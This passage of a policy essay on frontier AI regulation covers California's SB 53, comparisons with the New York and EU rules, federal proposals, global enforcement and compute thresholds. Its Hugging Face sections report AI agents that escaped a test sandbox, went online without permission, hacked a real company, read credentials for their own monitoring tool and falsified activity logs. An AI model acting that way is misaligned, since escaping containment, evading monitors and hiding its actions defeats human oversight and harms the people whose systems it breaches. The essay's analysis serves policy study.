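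Wiener turned some of these recommendations into a second bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

SB 53 makes some information public and reserves some for the state. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The most sensitive reports go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public cannot obtain them under the public records law. The arrangement is weak because the company chooses what to redact. SB 53 lacks a provision in SB 1047 that would have let the attorney general ask for the full documents, so the attorney general would probably have to open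 an investigation to get them.

The US Constitution also limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. The same court objected to another California law that required companies to assess whether their websites might expose children to harmful content.

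SB 53 is easier to defend. It leaves companies to describe their own practices, and the harms it covers are deaths, injuries and destruction of property, not offensive opinions. A company that wanted to challenge the law would probably start with the disclosure of its own judgements, such as that its next model might help someone build a weapon, because these are closer to opinions than a clear fact like the date of an accident. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws, and named forced disclosure as one possible ground.

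### Four sets of rules

The law places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers" (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework that explains how it judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. To count, the incident must also involve a model that gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision.

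The company must follow its own framework. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. Every three months or so, it must also send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. A company above the compute threshold but below the revenue limit only has to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

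New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The EU has had rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaking them. The duties are heaviest for models that could pose a "systemic risk", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them.

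| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | none |
| Public | safety framework, report on each model | safety framework, report on each model | summary of training data, some safety summaries |
| Officials only | incidents, risks of internal use | incidents | full safety framework and model reports, incidents |
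| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | voluntary | voluntary | outside evaluators in most cases |
| Protection for whistleblowers | staff who manage catastrophic risks | the state's general law | the EU's general law |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

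The European deadlines and the provisions on outside evaluators come from a code of practice. Companies may sign the code to show that they comply with the law, or show compliance another way.

Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect in January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, though the audits don't start until 2028.

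The biggest difference between Europe and the American states is who gets to read about a company's safety work. In California, anyone can read and criticise the framework a company publishes, but the company decides how much to include. The EU's AI Office receives the detailed documents, most of which never become public. The Commission can act on them by ordering a company to reduce a model's risks or take the model off the market, while California's attorney general can only sue for a fine.

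Those fines are small for a large developer. A company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $900 million. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity, and several violations could lead to several fines. Even so, a large developer could find it cheaper to pay than to delay a model by a day.

SB 53 was originally stronger. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, in response to the bill's opponents. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and made the risk assessments of internal models confidential. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Under another change, which attracted less attention, some kinds of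 incident would count only if they caused harm.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share open-weight models and data. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an AI agent, a program that works through a long task without someone directing each step, had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the break-in had happened during its own test of how well some of its models could hack. The models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

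OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that about a month before the main alarm, an internal team saw agents going online without permission and using an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised the alarm, but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in on its own before OpenAI contacted it.

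OpenAI then began notifying the owners of other accounts that its agents had used. A spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI published a long technical report on 26 August. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to another, previously undisclosed incident, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

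California's law, SB 53, apparently required none of this. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require an injury, a death or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

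Arnold and Llerena (2026) assessed these conditions soon after the hack in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the second condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered increased risk the hardest to show, because the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

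The evidence of deception became stronger in August, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. An unprompted attack on a real company also plausibly shows an increased risk of a larger one. So the state's answer was defensible, but the question was less clear-cut than Snow suggested. Arnold and Llerena's more basic complaint is that officials often can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the details that the report is supposed to supply.

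Other American laws did not clearly fill the gap. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and both define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the general rules. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but OpenAI was not publicly traded. Every state requires companies to notify people if a breach exposes certain personal data. A company that merely discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell the public.

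The EU's code comes closest, as it calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a covered model. OpenAI used two models in the test. One, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and according to Axios it did most of the hacking. A lawyer could therefore dispute whether the EU reporting duty applied.

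If SB 53 had required a report about the alarm of 27 June, the 15-day deadline would have been 12 July, four days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 30 June. But even a prompt report might not have helped Hugging Face, because SB 53 does not require anyone to warn the victim. The report must include only the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reason the incident qualifies for reporting and whether it involved internal use. Officials may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies.

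### What voluntary disclosure left out

OpenAI's voluntary account contained far more detail than SB 53 would have required. The company also let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done, but it set the limits of their investigation. Mission Local reports that the groups could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) drew attention to what the company had still not disclosed.

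Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought that the researchers did good work but that they said almost nothing about the organisation's failures. A company has more reason to withhold that information than any other, though publishing who knew what and when would help an attacker very little.

Voluntary disclosure also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because journalists and prosecutors can question them about incidents that others keep quiet. In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also announced an investigation. Investigators can demand evidence that SB 53's short form does not cover, but they usually start after the damage is done. Arnold and Llerena propose letting companies submit some information anonymously and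 combined with other companies' reports. This would protect a company that looks hard for problems, though officials would need to know which company sent a report if they had to intervene.

Wiener says that SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and he is probably right. The vetoed bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own without being asked, or if a developer's controls failed critically, though only when this demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm. The incident didn't have to involve injury or deception. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the hack. An auditor might have noticed what OpenAI's staff missed in May, or might have visited in March, too early to see the problem.

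### Has anyone complied?

The public can check that the frameworks exist and that California has an online portal for confidential reports, but very little else. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the portal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Starting in January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary of incidents, without naming the companies. If only a few companies are subject to the law and the summary reports no incidents, readers will not know whether any incidents happened that the law didn't require companies to report.

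In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53. It claimed that OpenAI had released a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". No fine under SB 53 is publicly known.

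The dispute shows a problem with letting companies write their own standards. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to write vague ones. Companies can also replace inconvenient promises. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if it approached certain dangers. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

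Still, the Midas Project could make its accusation only because it had a document to compare with the company's conduct. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep technical standards out of statutes, but it doesn't rule out having someone outside the company check whether it has met the standard it chose.

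Employees could do some of the checking. SB 53 forbids companies to punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, but not contractors. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, objects that late amendments left out many of the people who might speak up. An engineer on another team can still report a violation of the law under California's general whistleblower rules. But those rules may not protect an engineer who reports something dangerous that breaks no law, as may have been the case with the Hugging Face hack.

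### The company that asked for more rules

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had declined to support before Newsom signed it. The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that 18 days earlier Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such breaches.

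OpenAI's definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not an agent that broke into only the developer's own systems. OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems, where Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent that can get into the tool meant to watch it seems at least as worrying as one that steals test answers from another company.

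Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, saw a commercial advantage in OpenAI's request. He argued that monitoring staff and equipment would cost newcomers proportionately more, which would protect established companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had used the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Kimura added that the protections might be necessary anyway.

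Much of this objection doesn't apply for now, because start-ups with revenue below $500 million are exempt from most of SB 53. But the same limit means that a company with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model while publishing only the basic facts.

Regulators can also come to see things as the industry does, because people move between the two. Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's group, now works at Anthropic. *Trust but Verify* had an adviser who has since moved to OpenAI and an author who has moved to the state emergency office that receives the companies' reports. Such moves are hard to avoid in a small field, and the move to the emergency office gave the state expertise it badly needed. They are also a reason for regulators to publish as many of their decisions as possible.

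### Federal bills

The United States has no general federal law on AI. On 24 September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two from each party, introduced a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The commission already pursues companies that mislead customers. But a former official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* warned that companies might distrust its rule-making while critics accuse it of being political. Other proposals in Congress would make companies report AI attempts to evade human oversight, or show the commerce secretary that they have taken reasonable care to prevent harm.

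*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan, published in October by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, to make companies report how they use AI to develop new AI. If AI systems do more of the research, a company's private models could become far more capable than any the public has seen. A rule that applies when a product is released would then inform officials too late. Arnold and Llerena make a similar case for regular reports on unreleased models. They warn that requiring companies to share risk assessments can backfire unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments, because a company could avoid having to report risks by not looking for them.

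Officials would learn about a danger from these reports but would gain no power to stop it. Anthropic had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress that included such a power, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

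The burden of proof matters more here than the number of tests the law requires. Most of the evidence about a new model is inside the company, and even its own researchers may be unsure what the model will do. If the government has to prove imminent danger to stop a release, a model whose risks are uncertain can go ahead. A licensing system would block the same model because the company has to show that it is safe. Anthropic's draft would have given officials the harder case to prove, even though they would have had less information than the company.

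### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, along with evaluators working inside the companies, much as Hibbard had suggested in 2003. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training before the model was finished, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

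The main weakness of the Hugging Face inquiry was that the company under investigation decided what the investigators could examine. Resident evaluators would address this. An evaluator in the building in May could have asked about the first warnings while the test was still running. Evaluators would need the right to see internal records and to report to the government without the company's approval. Who paid them would also matter, because a company that can dismiss its evaluator has some control over the findings.

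David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit. Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a new rival could. But the waiting period would most restrict whoever had the strongest model, and in November that was likely to be Anthropic or OpenAI, so a company seeking an easy advantage would be unlikely to choose such a rule.

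Sacks's charge fits the October draft better, especially because the draft would override state laws and would not license evaluators. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak, while Sacks feared that Anthropic would benefit from strict rules. Both worries are reasonable, because a company can gain from a rule that burdens its rivals or from one that barely restrains anyone. Congress could reduce both risks by letting people with no stake in the result choose the tests and evaluators.

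The waiting period could also erase much of the American companies' public lead if Chinese developers did not wait too, because the best open-weight model, a Chinese one, was only about three months behind in early December.

### California again

California's legislature opened a new session in December with several bills that go beyond disclosure. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that lawmakers want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, examines two of the bills in *RTFB* (2026). He strongly supports Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which builds on SB 53, provided its technical faults are fixed.

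The other bill, SB 27, would limit the share of computing power that companies devote to AI research and set a minimum for spending on safety and security. It would also delay the use of new models in AI research. The government could eventually limit how fast or how far AI advances. Mowshowitz expects some very good objections to the bill's main provisions, but he supports it because he thinks AI could begin to improve itself rapidly within a year. He writes that he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. Another bill would impose an outright moratorium.

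Congress may prevent California from enforcing any of them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, that would create federal rules and override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. No one had introduced it by early December, and the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

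## 2006 to 2026: world government and the limits of global enforcement

California can fine a company in San Francisco but has no power over a laboratory in Beijing. How much this matters depends on how many people have to cooperate for a safeguard to work. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky sorted proposals for preventing catastrophes by how much cooperation they need. Some need everyone to cooperate, because one person or a small group can defeat them. Others need a majority, such as most voters in a country or most countries in the United Nations. The rest need only one group with enough talent and money.

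Yudkowsky considered plans unworkable if they need everyone's cooperation. He thought plans that need a majority sometimes succeed, but only with decades of effort and some luck. He usually found a single group's project the most plausible, since raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing global politics. By the same reasoning, one group can speed up a useful technology, but slowing a dangerous one requires a majority, and giving it up altogether usually requires everyone.

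He therefore hoped that one project would build a safe AI first, and that this AI could keep anyone else from building a dangerous one. If it could not, and if one hostile AI could destroy humanity despite all the friendly ones, people would keep building AIs until someone built the fatal one. He compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. AIs that stayed below a fixed level of ability would not help unless they could stop or defeat AIs that exceeded it.

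When Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on AI training in 2023, he was asking for something close to the unanimous cooperation he had once dismissed. But only those able to break the rule have to cooperate. As long as only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, a ceiling mainly needs the cooperation of the governments that control those companies. If each party independently has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 77% with five parties and 8% with fifty.

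### A single authority

An AI that could stop every rival project would in effect rule the world. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, had already called such an arrangement a singleton, meaning a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so the idea is broader than world government.

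Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, because people had moved from small bands to chiefdoms, states and alliances of states. A good singleton could end arms races that independent states cannot stop even when stopping would benefit them all. A bad one would be much worse than a bad government today, because people could not flee to another country, no rival could overtake it, and reformers would have no better neighbour to point to. With good enough surveillance, it might last forever.

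In 2019 Bostrom gave a stronger reason to consider central control. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are useful inventions, and grey ones bring both benefits and harms. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it, and nobody can put a ball back.

He illustrated this with an alternative history of the atomic bomb, in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion, without plutonium or enriched uranium, by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have wondered why. Some would have worked it out, and the glass, metal and batteries needed for a bomb were already everywhere.

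Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that almost everyone condemns, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

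### Why ordinary policing would fail

Police usually arrive after a crime, and the prospect of punishment deters most people from committing one, but not someone who is willing to die. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000. If each of them tried and the police stopped 99%, 80 would succeed. The police would have to stop more than 99.98% to bring the expected number of destroyed cities down to about one.

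Bostrom therefore described a system he called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones to which he deliberately gave an Orwellian name. Software watches the recordings, and officers check anything suspicious. He estimated that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Even if the software wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 every day, officers worldwide would have about 80,000 false alarms a day to check. A large police force could manage that, but controlling the officers would be harder.

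Bostrom thought that a general solution needs strong global governance as well as surveillance. Watching citizens does not restrain governments, which would be tempted to use a new weapon if it gave a decisive advantage to whoever struck first. And if one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its people would endanger all the others. The global body would only need to settle the conflicts between states that could devastate civilisation, and would not have to run schools or set taxes.

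Bostrom objected to waiting until a black ball appears before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and a blogger could explain a new method of mass destruction at any time. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he admitted that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism". Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce the danger.

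Bostrom did not recommend any of this, since he left most of the arguments against it out of the paper. He suggested starting with smaller measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer checks on buyers of biological supplies. Those measures are worth having even if no black ball exists. The argument for the Panopticon depends much more on whether one exists, and the example of the easy atomic bomb shows only that the laws of physics could have made such a weapon easy to build.

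### Caplan's objection

The economist Bryan Caplan had warned against world government in another chapter of the 2008 book. He argued that totalitarian governments have never been able to ignore the free countries around them, because their own citizens and officials can see that life is better there. A government can cut off contact with the outside world, but it then stagnates and falls behind. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no freer or richer country to compare it with.

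Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one. He called these figures guesswork. On his numbers, uniting the world adds about 25 percentage points to the risk of lasting tyranny. If tyranny and extinction are equally bad, world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least that much to be worthwhile. Caplan thought permanent tyranny might be worse than extinction.

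In a post for Econlib (2008), he also warned that those who turn to world government to handle catastrophic risks "could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism". Totalitarian movements have usually claimed that some grave danger justified great sacrifices. Caplan conceded that if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, a small risk of tyranny would be the lesser evil, but he thought history showed that people underrate doing nothing.

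Bostrom replied in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, but saw at least a modest chance that it would turn totalitarian later, when no free country remained to act as a safety valve. Bostrom had also pointed out that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subdue the rest without their consent. Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly for that to happen.

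So far AI has fitted Caplan's expectation, with rivals only months behind the leaders, though even that lead might be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Bostrom's 2019 paper added another answer, that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might pre-empt a more dangerous one begun in a panic. That is possible, but governments often keep and expand emergency powers, so the careful project might instead make the dangerous one easier to build.

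The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape it by moving to another country. Hughes's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008) complains that catastrophe researchers dwell on the risks of government and neglect those of anarchy. The case for some global enforcement is stronger than the case for a world state, because a body that can inspect computing centres does not need to control schools, courts and newspapers. But such a body would need some way to overrule the most powerful states, which are the best able to refuse.

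### Five steps, all necessary

To enforce a rule across borders, states have to agree on it, detect violations, identify who is responsible and punish them. They also have to keep members from leaving when the rule becomes inconvenient. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work about 33% of the time (0.8^5). Perfect detection would raise this only to 41%.

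Earlier attempts at global enforcement failed at different steps. The Baruch Plan never won Soviet agreement. Inspectors in Iraq missed an undeclared programme, and North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after inspectors caught it violating the terms. In Syria, investigators identified the government as responsible for several chemical attacks, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate.

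AI would make attribution harder. A company can rent computers in one country through a subsidiary in another, and a stolen or downloaded model looks the same wherever it runs. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned whose agent it was only because OpenAI disclosed it, and a government would have less reason to disclose that an agent was its own.

Leaving an AI agreement would also be easier than leaving a nuclear one. A country that quits a nuclear treaty may still need years to produce enough plutonium for a bomb, but one that quits an AI agreement keeps its chips, its researchers and any models it has trained. If it had to give three months' notice, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, it might nearly finish a training run before its withdrawal took effect. Members could reduce this advantage by keeping some of their chips in one another's territory,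 much as the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants wanted to spread nuclear plants among nations.

### What inspectors could count

Detection looks like the most promising step in enforcing rules on AI. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, pointed out that many stages in producing advanced AI chips depend on only one to three companies. By comparison, each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every advanced chip an identity number, keep a register of owners and randomly check that the chips are at their registered locations.

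Large computing centres are also hard to conceal. Belfield expected that by 2030 the biggest training run might need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. The buildings and their cooling equipment are visible in satellite images, and power companies know who their customers are.

Inspectors could also test whether chips are doing secret work. Belfield describes a proposal to send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an unreported training run may fail to answer in time, so inspectors can learn whether it is in use without seeing the owner's code or data. If a company secretly used 5% of its registered chips, challenges to 60 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one in secret use. As with the containers of plutonium, this test cannot detect chips that were never registered.

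Governments can keep track of researchers too. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and suspected that Americans were working on a bomb. A group of well-known AI researchers who suddenly stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site would attract similar attention. Watching thousands of engineers more closely would be intrusive, and an international inspectorate would probably learn more by protecting the ones who wanted to talk.

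Knowledge and finished models are much harder to monitor. A researcher can carry a better training method in their head, and a thief can copy a model's weights onto a few drives. An electricity meter shows that a computing centre is busy, but not whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Inspectors would also struggle to detect a small amount of extra training that gave an existing model a dangerous skill.

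### A threshold that has to fall

Most AI rules use the computation that went into a model as a rough guide to its abilities, because officials can estimate it before training begins. The guide becomes less accurate as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a rule that is meant to catch that ability must after *t* years use a threshold of

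10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* operations.

In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, falling nearly threefold each year. With *r* = 3, the threshold must drop to 10^26 ÷ 27, or about 4 × 10^24, after three years.

Progress is probably faster now. In November 2026 METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the prediction error of the company's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This is a reason to try a higher value of *r*, though it doesn't tell us which value, since some of the improvement may come from larger computers.

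The table compares a threefold yearly fall with a tenfold one. It also gives the number of Rubin chips needed to do the training in 100 days, assuming each has a peak speed of 4 × 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice.

| Years from now | Threefold fall: operations | Chips | Tenfold fall: operations | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 7,200 | 10^26 | 7,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2,400 | 10^25 | 720 |
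| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 800 | 10^24 | 72 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 270 | 10^23 | 7 |

At about 2.5 kilowatts per chip, today's training run would draw 18 megawatts, which inspectors could hardly miss. If the computing needed fell tenfold each year, the same run would draw about 18 kilowatts after three years, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars. Newer chips would make the run even easier to hide.

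Belfield writes that governments intend compute thresholds to rise, so that they apply only to the few most advanced models. This keeps the burden on small developers low and the focus on the newest dangers. Lowering the thresholds instead would keep older dangers under control, but the rules would soon cover universities and ordinary businesses. Governments could combine the two approaches, with strict duties for the largest training runs and lighter ones, such as registration, for smaller runs. Even then, a worldwide limit on training would mostly delay the danger, and governments would have to use the delay to prepare defences. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across scattered computers, would weaken the case for his proposals.

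### An agency, a ban or a small group

The mildest of the main proposals is Belfield's International AI Agency, an inspection agency that would help countries share the benefits of AI and check that national regulators enforce common safeguards. Under a second agreement, only countries that the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips, which would give them a reason to join. Governments might accept the agency because they would lose little control over their own companies. But it would permit dangerous work under supervision, and its inspectors would face the same problem as Hibbard's, that a very capable AI can pass tests without being safe.

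A treaty that halts superintelligence would avoid that judgement. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, published a draft. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2023. Four Rubin chips have about that much computing power at 16-bit precision. Any larger unregistered group would be a violation in itself, as a uranium mine outside the authority's control would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Because better methods would undermine the limit, the draft also restricts research into them. That restriction would be the hardest part to enforce, because the research needs far less equipment than a large training run and much of it resembles ordinary computer science.

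A ban would also require states to give up more, because they would lose the profits, medical advances and military advantages they expect from AI. Each would have to trust the others to do the same. An inspection agency could still be useful despite some cheating, but one successful secret project might defeat the purpose of a ban.

A few friendly states could act sooner. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies combine their most advanced training in one public-private project, starting with a pilot and later absorbing the remaining private projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Allies already share intelligence and could protect the results together. But China would be left out and might see the project as an attempt at domination and speed up its own. An agreement between the United States and China alone would need only two signatures and cover most of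 the leading developers, so it would be far more useful than a treaty among a hundred other countries. Mistrust between the two is the main reason that neither kind of agreement exists.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that this mistrust is mistaken. Politicians and companies in both countries say that safety rules would hand victory to the other side. Abiri replies that leads in AI do not last, since the measured gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. On this view, a country that drops its safeguards gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage, and its rivals soon have the same dangerous capabilities. Supporters of the race can use the same figure to argue that even a short pause would lose them the lead. Abiri's argument is weaker the more a small lead matters, and weakest if the first country to automate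 AI research gains an advantage that keeps growing.

### The companies ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control it. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" this work.

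Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easier to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

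Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI labs hesitate to act alone. Suppose two labs each value the outcome at 3 if both slow down and at 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other lab does, racing is worth one point more, so both race and get 2. If inspectors can detect racing and each detection brings a penalty of 2, the result depends on how often they detect it. At 40% the average penalty is 0.8, and racing is still the better choice. At 60% the average penalty is 1.2, and both labs do better by slowing down. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, better monitoring works only if somebody is ready to impose the penalty.

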